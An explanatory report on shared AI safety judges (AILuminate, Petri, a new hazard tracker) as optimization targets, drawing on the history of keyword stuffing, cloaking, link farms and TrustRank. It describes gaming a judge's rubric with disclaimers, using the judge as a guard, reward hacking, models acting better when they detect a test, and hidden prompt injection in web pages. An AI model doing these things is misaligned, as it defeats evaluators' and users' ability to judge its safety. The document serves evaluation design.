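# A widely shared AI safety judge as an optimization target for the systems it grades

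## What is an AI safety judge, and who shares one?

An AI safety judge is an AI model, or a group of models, that reads another AI system's outputs and scores how safe they are against written criteria. Testers use judges because one test of a chatbot can yield 12,000 answers, more than people can keep up with. RAND, the American policy research institute, also cites the high cost and slow speed of expert human grading. Its researchers say that AI graders show bias and low robustness and tend to disagree with experts, particularly on specialized scientific or safety-critical subjects.

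A shared judge is one whose verdicts many developers, buyers or regulators rely on, while some other judges are used only by the company that built them. A good score from a shared judge can bring in customers and may one day determine whether a system reaches the market. This gives developers a reason for tailoring, which means changing a system to raise its score from a particular judge, whether or not the system becomes safer. Website owners similarly tailored their sites to search engines once a high Google ranking became worth money.

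### One answer, from prompt to grade

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and universities. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works in enough detail to trace a hypothetical answer through it.

The process starts with a test item, a single prompt or scenario that the tester sends to the system. Suppose the prompt comes from someone who is going abroad for two weeks and asks whether they can skip their blood-pressure tablets because they don't want to pack them. The chatbot answers that two weeks without the tablets makes little difference to most people, and this answer is the output.

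The judge then compares the output with the rubric, the written criteria. AILuminate's rubric covers twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation, and the answer about the tablets falls under "specialized advice". An answer may give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it includes a disclaimer, anywhere in the text, that the advice may be unreliable and that the person should consult a professional. Under the guidelines, graders must ignore whether the advice is true. The invented answer has no disclaimer, so it violates the rubric.

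Several evaluator models contribute to the verdict, and each assigns one probability to "safe" and another to "unsafe". An evaluator that puts 90 percent on "unsafe" is fairly sure, while one that puts 55 percent there is nearly undecided. Entropy, the standard measure of this uncertainty, is 0.47 bits in the first case and 0.99 in the second. MLCommons tunes a threshold based on entropy to make each evaluator stricter or more lenient, then combines the labels by a rule it keeps confidential. Ghosh and colleagues do say that the rule is meant to let as few violating answers as possible pass as safe. As a result, the judge marks harmless answers as violations at a high rate. Three human raters label each answer in a sample, and MLCommons uses the majority label to train the evaluators.

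Last comes the aggregate score, the share of answers that violate the rubric:

S = (violating answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download. The grade is Poor if the ratio is 3 or more, Fair if it is from 1.5 up to 3, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and Very Good if it is 0.5 or less. Excellent does not depend on the reference system and requires a violation rate of 0.1 percent or less.

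Say the invented chatbot gives 240 violating answers out of 12,000, or 2 percent, and the reference system's rate is 1.6 percent. The ratio is 1.25, so the chatbot's grade is Good. A grade of Very Good requires 96 violations or fewer, so 144 verdicts, about one answer in 83, would have to change from violating to non-violating. The developer would like the verdict on the advice about the tablets to be one of them.

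The developer can easily change the verdict to non-violating by adding a sentence to every medical answer saying that the information may be wrong and that the user should see a doctor. The advice about the tablets is still just as bad. A user who reads the disclaimer may be somewhat safer, and a grader with no medical training could hardly apply a stricter rule, but the score rises by more than safety does.

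### What a developer can aim at

Writing the disclaimer requires knowing only the rubric, which MLCommons publishes, and not the test items or the evaluator models. The items, rubric and judge model are separate targets, so a defence that protects one can leave the others exposed.

A developer who has the test items can train the system to answer those prompts well, but its behaviour on other prompts may not improve. A developer who targets the rubric trains the system to meet the literal wording of the criteria, as with the disclaimer, which raises its scores even on unseen prompts. A developer can also exploit the judge model's blind spots, which are kinds of unsafe output that it scores as safe. Any model has blind spots, but they are unintended and so don't appear in the rubric. Finding them requires access to the model or at least to many of its verdicts.

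Many chatbots run behind a guard model, a filter that blocks bad outputs before the user sees them. A developer could also exploit the judge model in a cruder way, by using it as the guard. The guard would then block any output the judge would mark down but let through the unsafe outputs the judge misses, so the system could get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. Ghosh and colleagues give this as the reason for withholding the identity of AILuminate's evaluators.

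Even an ordinary output filter can raise a system's grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists fifteen systems from 2024, including two models from the French company Mistral, each listed with and without output moderation. Both models rose from Fair to Good with moderation on. Those filters presumably made the systems safer, but if a filter were copied from the judge, nobody could tell from the grade how much safer the system had become.

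AILuminate's design gives some protection against training on the prompts. MLCommons draws its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so a system that has memorized the practice set should do noticeably worse on the official one. Comparing the two scores is much less effective against other kinds of tailoring, because a system that has adapted to the rubric or to the evaluators' blind spots will do about equally well on both sets if the same criteria and evaluators apply to each.

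### What the verdicts are for

The optimization pressure on a judge depends on how it is used. If a tester only publishes scores, the judge grades each finished system once. When the judge informs release decisions, it may be used repeatedly, because a developer can test a candidate, fix what failed and test again. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's single top-level grade for yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use.

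The pressure to score well is greatest when developers train the system on the judge's scores. Training uses the scores to adjust the system's internal settings, perhaps many thousands of times, and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If responses with disclaimers score well, the system learns to add disclaimers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a training signal in a way its designers did not intend.

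In practice these uses overlap. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Under the plan, developers get practice tests "to guide iterative model tuning" and then official tests, and MLCommons condenses the results into a risk label for buyers and other non-specialists. A developer who repeatedly tunes and tests a model is running a slow training loop in which people make the adjustments. Improving models is a legitimate use of a safety test, but the practice score can rise whether the system has become safer or has only been tailored to the test.

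### The judges in shared use

An early attempt at standardization came from Stanford University in November 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five existing safety benchmarks on 24 prominent models, with an AI model grading the answers in four of the five. They ran the tests because 13 of the 24 models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model, had no published result on any of the five benchmarks. The leaderboard has since grown to 81 models, and Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* now marks one of the five benchmarks as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between models.

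AILuminate followed in December 2024. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that none of the graded systems had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the evaluator. MLCommons now describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. Ghosh and colleagues had published only a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest on request, so MLCommons appears to have made the full set public since. The benchmark is limited to tests of one prompt and one reply, and its prompts imitate naive or moderately knowledgeable users, never an expert attacker who adapts to the system. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that, because of evaluator error, a result's error band can span more than one grade.

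MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the organizations whose people have worked on the benchmarks, so developers have helped make the test that grades them. The AI Verify Foundation, which a Singapore government agency owns, is a partner. The evidence that buyers use the grades is weaker. MLCommons encourages organizations to cite them when assessing vendors, but that does not show that any purchasing department has done so.

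Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, instead tests conduct over a whole conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a model in each of three roles: auditor, target and judge. The auditor invents a user and a situation from a short seed instruction, then talks to the target for up to 30 turns, going back to try another approach when the target resists. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user without being asked to), with a written justification that cites particular messages. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds. The seeds and dimensions are public, and users can add their own.

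The user also chooses the judge model. Two organizations that use Petri may therefore share the test items and the rubric but use different judge models, which may not have the same blind spots. In practice they may also share a judge, because the example commands in the documentation use a Claude model as the judge and some users will probably copy them unchanged.

Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models tend to sabotage AI research. The institute's red team, the staff who probe models for weaknesses, now also helps develop Petri. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that the rest of the industry would regard the results as neutral.

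The newest of these measures is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan publishes the results but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark covers 25 scenarios and that cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to tell which buyers or regulators will depend on it.

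### Why share a judge at all

The gaps that Kaiyom and colleagues found in 2024 are the best argument for sharing a judge. When each developer picks its own tests, buyers often have no common score for comparing two models. Sharing also saves money. AILuminate needed 24,000 prompts from three suppliers, two firms to label sample answers and a set of specially trained evaluators, and few buyers would pay for that on their own. A developer that grades its own system also has an obvious conflict of interest. An outside judge reduces that conflict even when developers sit on the working group, as they do at MLCommons.

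The same features raise the reward for tailoring a system to the judge. Finding a judge's blind spot, or working out which phrases satisfy its rubric, takes roughly the same effort whether ten customers read the score or ten thousand, but the reward grows with the number of readers. A trick that fools one test would win a hundred sales if a hundred buyers all relied on that test, but only one if each buyer ran a different test. In the second case, most developers would find it easier to make the system better. A shared judge also raises the reward for honest improvement, so the outcome depends on which approach takes less effort per point of score, and that will vary with the judge.

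### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimize for it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, each of which has a counterpart in safety judging.

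The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. A score is true safety plus the judge's error, so whoever picks the highest score picks partly for error. In the simplest case, where safety and error vary independently along bell curves, the expected true advantage of a candidate is its measured advantage multiplied by

Var(safety) ÷ (Var(safety) + Var(error))

where Var stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores ten points above average is on expectation only five points safer. A developer who tests twenty versions of a chatbot and ships the top scorer has probably shipped one that the judge flattered.

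In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extreme. Typical chatbots that refuse more of AILuminate's hazardous prompts tend to be safer. But a chatbot that refused every prompt would have no violations and earn the grade Excellent, while being useless to someone asking how to treat a burn. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index meant to address this failure. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones.

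The causal variant arises when the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Careful systems tend to write disclaimers, so disclaimers are a fair sign of care, but a developer who adds them to a careless system does not make it careful.

In the adversarial variant, someone knows the measure and has a different goal. For example, a vendor who wants to make a sale learns which unsafe outputs the judge passes and steers the system towards them.

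Only the adversarial variant requires bad faith. A developer who sincerely wants a safer chatbot and trusts the score can run into any of the other three.

All four get worse as more people optimize harder for one measure, but so far no single judge dominates and the effort is spread out. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for buyers, launched its index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker, with its own mix of five evaluations and 56 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks, which include safety, remains sparse. A developer with a disappointing AILuminate grade can usually leave it out of the announcement and lose little. A website that disappeared from Google's results in the 2000s couldn't ignore the problem in the same way,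 which is why the evidence on what people do to a dominant judge comes mostly from search.

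## How did websites game search rankings?

Search spam means changing a web page, or the links that lead to it, so that the page ranks higher without becoming more useful. A newspaper called this "spamdexing" in May 1996, two years before Google became a company. Search engines can't measure usefulness directly, so they rank pages by things a computer can count, called signals. Many signals take less work to fake than a good page takes to write.

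In *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked with experts at a major search company to classify the tricks websites used. Some tricks raised a page's relevance score, which measures how well its words match the query. Others raised its importance score, which measures how popular the page seems to be, mostly from the links that point to it. A third group raised neither score and only hid the other tricks from human visitors.

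### Keyword stuffing and hidden text

The oldest techniques exploited relevance. Search engines computed it with variants of a formula called TF-IDF, which multiplies two numbers for every word that the query and the page share, and adds up the results:

relevance = sum of (TF × IDF)

Term frequency (TF) is a word's share of all the words on a page. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its TF is 0.2. Four of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, so its IDF is 10, and the page's score for the query "apple" is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the page's owner adds "apple" twelve more times, the word makes up 18 of 42 words and the score rises to about 4.3, although the page tells the reader nothing more about apples.

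This kind of repetition helps a page rank for one query. Spammers who wanted traffic from many queries dumped hundreds of unrelated words onto a page, sometimes whole dictionaries. This worked best on rare queries, where so few pages matched that even a poor match ranked near the top. Search Engine Watch's *WordPress Caught Spamming After Enlisting To Fight Spam* gives an example from 2005. The writer was looking for the phone number of a chicken restaurant in Amesbury, England, and found a fake "Amesbury Business Directory" among Google's top results. The page listed 27 towns and villages, followed by a long string of terms such as "accountants" and "adverse debt advice", so that it could match searches for almost any trade in those places. Its owner hoped visitors would click on the ads.

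Search engines gave extra weight to words in certain places, so spammers stuffed keywords into page titles, web addresses and the clickable text of links. They also stuffed the keyword tags in a page's header, which browsers don't display, until search engines gave those tags little or no weight. Site owners who had filled in the tags accurately lost the benefit too.

Stuffing made a page unpleasant to read, so owners hid the extra words, for instance by printing them in the same color as the background. Large companies did this too. In February 2006, Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who worked on web spam, mentioned one in his post *Ramping up on international webspam*. It was a car maker whose European site had hidden text on its front page, and Google had removed the site from its results for 30 days.

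### Doorway pages and cloaking

Hidden text sat on the same page that visitors saw, but a doorway page let a site show visitors a different page from the one the search engine ranked. Search engines collect pages with programs called crawlers. Unlike browsers, crawlers at the time did not run the scripts on a page, so a site could fill a page with search phrases and add a script that sent human visitors straight to another page. This exploited the same ranking signal as before, textual relevance, but the owner no longer had to worry about how the text read.

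In the best-known case, Google removed BMW's German site from its index in February 2006. DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006) reported that the site's code repeated popular search terms such as "new cars" and "used cars" where users would not see them. According to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*, BMW argued in its defence that a doorway page full of the German word for "used car" led to its used-car sales page, which is what someone searching for a second-hand BMW would want.

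That defence has some force, because BMW's visitors were much better served than the writer looking for chicken in Amesbury. But the Google rule that Cutts cited forbade showing crawlers and users different content, whether or not the users were satisfied. If a site may choose what the crawler reads, its ranking depends on a page that no visitor sees, and the search engine cannot tell a harmless substitution from a harmful one.

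Cloaking achieves the same separation on the web server, which sends crawlers one document and people another. The server identifies crawlers by the internet address of the request or the name that the requesting program gives. An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would be doing something similar. In 2004, Google banned WhenU, an advertising-software company, for cloaking and reinstated it after 42 days, according to Search Engine Watch. Some sites used cloaking legitimately, sending crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which made indexing easier. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought some search engines might welcome this.

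### PageRank

All of these techniques rely on the owner's control over the page. Links looked like a better signal because most of the links to a page come from other people. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) introduced Google with this argument, when its index held 24 million pages. Brin and Page complained that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial search engines returned its own search page among the first ten results for its own name, and that some advertisers set out to mislead automated search engines.

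Their measure of importance, PageRank, gives a page credit for each incoming link. The credit is larger if the linking page is itself important, and smaller if that page links to many others. In the notation that later papers use, the PageRank of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − c)/N + c × [PR(T1)/L(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/L(Tn)]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and L(T1) is the number of links going out of T1. The constant c, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. (In print, the first term of the 1998 formula is 1 − c without the division by N. But Brin and Page also state that all the scores add up to one, which requires the division.)

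PageRank models a person clicking through the web at random. At each step, the person has an 85 percent chance of following a random link on the current page and a 15 percent chance of jumping to a random page from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the person spends there in the long run. Random jumps still reach a page that nobody links to, so its score is 0.15/N, where N is the total number of pages.

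Brin and Page described a variant of PageRank in which the random jumps lead only to one page or a chosen group of pages. They wrote that this variant could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system" for a higher ranking. They did not claim this for the ordinary version, though people sometimes say they did.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the PageRank of one or more target pages. Link farms appeared in 1999, before Google was dominant. Search-optimization firms built the early ones to influence Inktomi, a search engine that regularly dropped pages with few incoming links. Inktomi was an attractive target because a trick that worked on it also worked on the several other search services that used its results, including Yahoo.

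Take a farm with one target and k boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, the target links back to all k of them, and nobody else links to the farm. Call the target's PageRank t and each boosting page's PageRank b. The target splits its credit k ways and each boosting page passes on all of its own, so the PageRank formula gives

b = (1 − c)/N + c × t/k

t = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b

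Putting the first equation into the second gives

t = (1 − c)/N + ck(1 − c)/N + c²t

and therefore

t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N

Since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), the target's score is

t = (1 + ck) / (N(1 + c))

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) arrive at the same expression in *Link Spam Alliances* and prove that no other way of linking the same pages gives the target a higher score.

With 100 boosting pages and c at 0.85, the target scores 86/(1.85N), or about 46.5/N. That is 310 times the score of a page without incoming links and 46 times the average page's score of 1/N. The farm collects the small score that every page gets for existing and concentrates nearly half of the farm's total on the target. Its 101 pages together hold 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, so it doesn't create any PageRank. Without the links back from the target, credit would stop at the target, which would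 score only 12.9/N.

The calculation also supports part of the 1998 claim. If random jumps lead only to pages the search company has chosen, and the farm is not among them, the (1 − c)/N terms disappear from both equations. This leaves t = c²t, whose only solution is zero, so an isolated farm of any size would score zero. A farm with some links from real sites would still score something, so the defence depends on how hard those links are to get. TrustRank, a 2004 method for separating reputable pages from spam, developed a similar idea.

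Under ordinary PageRank, each extra page a spammer creates to boost a target page adds about 0.46/N to the target's score, with no diminishing returns, where N is the number of pages on the web. The cost of domain names and hosting limited how many pages spammers could add. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted that large link farms had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier but were very common by 2005, because these had become so cheap.

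### Did link farms work?

A survey of the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003 suggests that websites did game search rankings. The researchers grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites, ranked the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each holding 5 percent of the total. They drew 50 sites at random from each group. Of the 748 that still existed and could be classified, 135 (18 percent) were spam.

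Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report these figures as the share of sites that were spam. Because each group held the same amount of PageRank and contributed about the same number of sites, 18 percent is probably closer to the share of all PageRank that spam sites had captured, which is arguably more worrying. Two other surveys, from 2002 and 2003, counted individual pages and found that 6.9 and 8.1 percent were spam.

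Spam had also reached sites with very high scores. The top group contained only 86 sites and the second group the next 665. Almost 20 percent of the sampled sites in the second group were spam, but the exact percentage is unreliable because groups averaged about 37 usable sites, which would make the spam perhaps seven sites. Sites in the second group had on average some 2,300 times the average site's PageRank. If the farm formula is applied to whole sites instead of pages, an isolated farm would need about 5,000 boosting sites to reach that score. This was more feasible than it sounds, because some spammers configured their servers to answer to any name within a domain, and the survey counted roughly each name as a site.

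In 2005, a page from one link farm, techdictionary.com, was the second result for "Kaiser pharmacy" at a major search engine. The site had a few lines of dictionary definitions and repeated the same content across thousands of pages, each linking to dozens of others. Nothing on the page would have helped patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care company, find a pharmacy.

### Comment spam and spam blogs

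A farm did better with links from real websites, and spammers could get these from blogs, where anyone could post a comment containing a link. The search engine counted the link as though the blog's author had recommended the page. The farm formula gives the value of such a link. Suppose a blog post has a PageRank of 20/N and ten outgoing links, including one in a spammer's comment. That link passes 2/N to the farm's target, which raises the target's score as much as 13 extra boosting pages would. Posting a short comment such as "nice story" takes less effort than building 13 pages, and software can post thousands of such comments.

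By January 2005 comment spam was bad enough to make competitors cooperate. Hicks (2005), in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*, reported that Google, Yahoo, Microsoft's MSN and the blog-software company Six Apart would all support a tag called "nofollow". Blog software could add the tag to links in comments, and Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) explained that those links would then earn no credit in its rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google to Introduce the Nofollow Link Tag Attribute* (2005) mildly criticized the tag on the day of the announcement. Comment spam continued, and Granneman, in *An analysis of splogs*, cites figures from Akismet, a spam filter for blogs, which suggest that more than nine in ten blog comments were spam. In January 2019 Google closed the comments on its own blog for webmasters, and Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google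 webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes Google's explanation that most of them were off-topic or spam.

Spammers also ran blogs. In *Characterizing the Splogosphere*, Kolari, Java and Finin define spam blogs, or splogs, as blogs created only to carry ads or raise the PageRank of other sites, using machine-generated or stolen text. Splogs exploited links, as link farms did, and also the demand for fresh content. Blogs sent out a short notice, or ping, when they had a new post, and blog search engines used these pings to find content to index.

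In December 2005, UMBC ebiquity, a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published *Welcome to the Splogosphere*. It covered more than 40 million posts from about 14 million blogs, based on four weeks of pings (notices of new posts) sent to Weblogs.com, and found that 75 percent of the posts came from spam blogs. A program did the classifying with an estimated accuracy of about 90 percent, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower, but it would still be well over half. Users of blog search saw a smaller share of spam. InformationWeek's *Spam Blogs Pollute Internet Searches* (2006) reported that about one in five new posts indexed by Technorati, a leading blog search engine, was fake. The search companies were evidently catching much of the spam, but they had to process three spam posts for every real one.

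### Paid links and content farms

Spammers with money could buy credit from a site that already had it. The arithmetic of link farms shows why both sides would agree to the deal. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out what happens when the targets of two farms link to each other and stop linking back to their own boosting pages. For farms with k and m boosting pages, the first target's score becomes

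(ck + c²m) / (N(1 + c)) + 1/N

If two farms of 100 pages each formed an alliance, their targets' scores would rise from 46.5/N to 86/N. If one farm had 100 pages and the other 1,000, the small farm's target would rise more than ninefold, from 46.5/N to about 437/N, while the large farm's would rise only 9 percent, from 460/N to about 499/N. The small farm's owner would therefore have good reason to pay the large farm's owner for the alliance. The paper says that some alliances came from a financial agreement between a "client" and a "service provider".

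Respectable sites also sold credit. So many bloggers linked to the website of WordPress, which is free blogging software, that Google's browser toolbar showed a PageRank of 8 out of 10 for its home page. In March 2005 a blogger discovered that the site was hosting articles on subjects such as asbestos, mortgages and debt consolidation. Search Engine Watch put the number at nearly 200,000 pages, and Search Engine Roundtable's *WordPress Found Spamming Search Engines* (2005) put it at more than 120,000. The home page linked to the articles with links that were invisible in a modern browser.

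A company called Hot Nacho supplied the articles and paid WordPress a flat fee to host them. *WordPress Under Fire for Search-Engine Spamming* (Hicks, 2005) quotes Matthew Mullenweg, the project's lead developer, as calling the arrangement an experiment, begun when donations were falling and expenses rising. WordPress had signed up to support the nofollow tag only two months before. Mullenweg later told Search Engine Watch that he had thought of the articles as advertising and hadn't realized they were a form of web spam. He had added the hidden links himself, which he said was wrong.

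A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap articles, each written around a phrase that people search for, and earns money from the ads beside them. Like keyword stuffing, it exploits relevance, but its text is readable and so harder to tell from genuine articles. Search Engine Roundtable puts the price of an article at $3. Many were about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, because lawyers looking for clients paid $52.08 for each click on an ad for that word. One click therefore cost the advertiser as much as 17 articles, though the advertising company would have kept part of the money. The ads came from Google's own program, so Google was helping to pay for pages that it was also removing.

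It isn't clear how well the scheme worked. Hicks found two of the articles at positions 26 and 29 in Yahoo's results for "pet insurance", where few people would see them. Search Engine Watch tried several searches on mesothelioma and found none of the articles ranking well, but by then the pages were already disappearing from the index. With this many pages, even one or two visitors to each would have added up to a large audience.

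Paid links became a national story in the United States in February 2011, when *The New York Times* reported that links on unrelated websites had helped the department-store chain J.C. Penney reach the top of Google's results. *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam*, in The Week, collected the reactions, including one from Matt Rosoff of Business Insider, who estimated that "tens of thousands" of sites were doing exactly the same thing. Few people seem to have been surprised by his estimate.

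### The optimization business

Search engine optimizers, or SEOs, were behind most of these cases. They are consultants who help websites rank higher, and *Ranking Billions of Web Pages Using Diodes* traces their rise to the millions of dollars in revenue that a place on the first page of results could bring. Some of their work is useful, such as organizing a site so that people and crawlers can find their way around it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina acknowledged this but judged that most SEOs also spammed.

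The optimizers often disagreed, partly over the definition of spam. Some called a page spam only if it ranked for queries unrelated to its subject. By that definition, a link farm for a real shoe shop was "ethical" as long as the page was about shoes. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina counted anything that raised a page's ranking without raising its true value. After the scandal, Jonas Luster, who was setting up a foundation for WordPress, argued that spam needs an unwilling carrier, such as someone else's mailbox or comment section, and that WordPress had used only its own site. Search Engine Watch replied that search engines decide what counts as spam in their own results. In practice, the search engines' definition was the one that mattered because they controlled the listings.

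Intermediaries also made it easier for a company to avoid asking questions. BMW got its doorway pages from an agency called Netbooster. WordPress rented out space and let Hot Nacho supply the articles. When Google removed BMW's site, Cutts expected the company to explain who had created the pages before the site could return. Managers of link exchanges also had to check on their own members, because some accepted incoming links but hid or left out the links they owed in return.

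Honest owners also had reasons to hire an optimizer. Rankings are relative, so a shop that does nothing wrong still moves down when a competitor cheats its way up. Brin and Page had observed in 1998 that people look only at the first few tens of results, so few would see a good page in 80th place. The owner could report the competitor and wait, or pay for some links. Many presumably bought links, believing that everyone else did too.

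Some good sites were also hard for a crawler to read. Osborne Clarke's *bmw site blacklisting raises issues* reports Netbooster's explanation that BMW's site was built in Java and would have been invisible to search engines without the extra pages. Netbooster was defending its own work, but the problem was real, and the honest fix would have been to rebuild the site so that crawlers and people could read the same pages. A milder form of optimization became routine even at newspapers. *The New York Times* printed its exposé of J.C. Penney under the headline "The Dirty Little Secrets of Search", and The Week noticed that the online version had a different title, beginning "Search Optimization". The new title described the article accurately and deceived nobody, but it was written partly for search engines.

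### AI-written answers

Search engines now often answer questions directly, using an AI model that reads several web pages and writes a summary. Website owners can try to get their page among those the model reads, where the older techniques still apply, and they can try to influence what the model writes after reading it.

Prompt injection is the bluntest way of doing the latter. Someone puts an instruction where a model will read it, hoping the model will follow it instead of treating it as part of the page. The text can be invisible to human readers, like the hidden keywords of twenty years ago. But hidden keywords could only move a page up or down a list, and users still saw the competing results. A successful injection could change the answer itself, and a user who reads only the answer might never see a competing page.

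In February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Microsoft had blocked prompt-injection attacks aimed at manipulating AI engines. We can't tell from blocked attacks how many others succeeded, and a site owner who writes a page in a style that models tend to quote would not show up as an attacker.

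## How did search engines respond, and how well did it work?

At first, search companies relied mostly on specialists who looked for spam pages. When they found one, the company stopped crawling it and removed it from the index. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, called this work slow and very expensive but critical to a search engine's success. Gyöngyi needed weeks to check about 2,000 sites by hand, a tiny fraction of the AltaVista index. Most later defences used a small amount of human judgement to cover more of the web.

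### Detecting spam by its statistics

In one approach, people label examples of spam and a program learns what those examples have in common. Signs of spam include an unusual share of repeated words, or a site with thousands of host names, each naming a different camera and lens case, that all lead to the same internet address. Google's current system, SpamBrain, uses AI to detect spam. Google improves it from time to time to catch new kinds of spam, and calls a notable improvement a spam update. One finished rolling out in June 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

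Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many good pages. Suppose it catches 90 percent of spam pages and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. Suppose also that 8 percent of pages are spam, about what the 2003 page survey found. Out of 1,000 pages, the detector would flag 72 of the 80 spam pages and about 18 of the 920 good ones, so one flagged page in five would be good. A stricter threshold would flag fewer good pages but miss more spam. People also train detectors on tricks they have already noticed. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper, observed that no universal method could detect all kinds of spam at once.

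### TrustRank

TrustRank works from the other end, starting with pages that people have checked and found to be good. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Mathematically, it is the variant of PageRank in which random jumps lead only to chosen pages. All the starting weight, which ordinary PageRank spreads evenly, goes to a small set of trusted pages, called seeds. The trust score of page A is

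TR(A) = (1 − c) × d(A) + c × [TR(T1)/L(T1) + … + TR(Tn)/L(Tn)]

Here d(A) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if A is a seed, and 0 if it isn't. The other symbols mean the same as in PageRank. Trust fades with each step away from the seeds because of the damping factor. A page with hundreds of outgoing links also passes only a little trust along each one, which makes sense because its owner probably didn't check them all carefully.

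The best seeds are sites from which a person can reach many others. To find them, Gyöngyi and his co-authors ran PageRank on the AltaVista index with all the links reversed. The top of the list was full of spam. Spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a catalog of websites, partly to make their sites look like useful hubs, and so had in effect gamed the selection method before anyone used it. The researchers dropped every site missing from the major web directories, which cut the top 25,000 to about 7,900. Gyöngyi inspected the first 1,250 of these and kept 178. Each was run by an identifiable organization, such as a university or government body, which made it less likely to turn into spam later.

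The researchers then regrouped the 748 sites from their spam survey, using trust instead of PageRank. The top five groups contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, spam had appeared as high as the second group and made up half of the ninth and tenth. Spam sites that PageRank had placed in the second group fell seven groups on average when ranked by trust.

TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. If a search engine had kept only the top ten trust groups, 86 percent of the sampled sites it kept would have been good, barely more than the 82 percent in the whole sample. It would also have thrown out 45 percent of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so they had no trust, whether they were good or bad. These sites already ranked near the bottom, but every honest new site starts out as one of them. Gyöngyi, one of the method's inventors, also decided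 himself which sites counted as spam. He had learned to do this by watching a search company's experts, and the paper acknowledges the risk of bias.

### What a trusted link is worth

An isolated link farm has zero trust, however many pages it contains. But suppose that one trusted page links to the farm's target and passes on trust x. The target shares its trust among k boosting pages, and they send it back, reduced by the damping factor at each step. If t is the target's trust and b is each boosting page's trust,

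b = c × t/k

t = x + c × k × b = x + c²t

and therefore

t = x / (1 − c²)

With c at 0.85, the target ends up with about 3.6x. The formula no longer includes the number of boosting pages, so a farm with one boosting page multiplies the link's value as much as a farm with 10,000. The owner could always gain by adding pages under PageRank, but an extra page adds nothing under TrustRank. Each further link from a trusted page, however, is worth about 3.6 times the trust it carries, so a spammer would do better to seek those links than to make more pages.

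Gyöngyi and colleagues already knew that spammers could get links from good pages. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards. They also built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of Unix documentation, which attracted honest links and contained hidden links to spam. In the paper's seven-page example, a bad page with a link from a seed page scores 0.13, higher than a good page that scores 0.12 and another that scores 0 because no page links to it.

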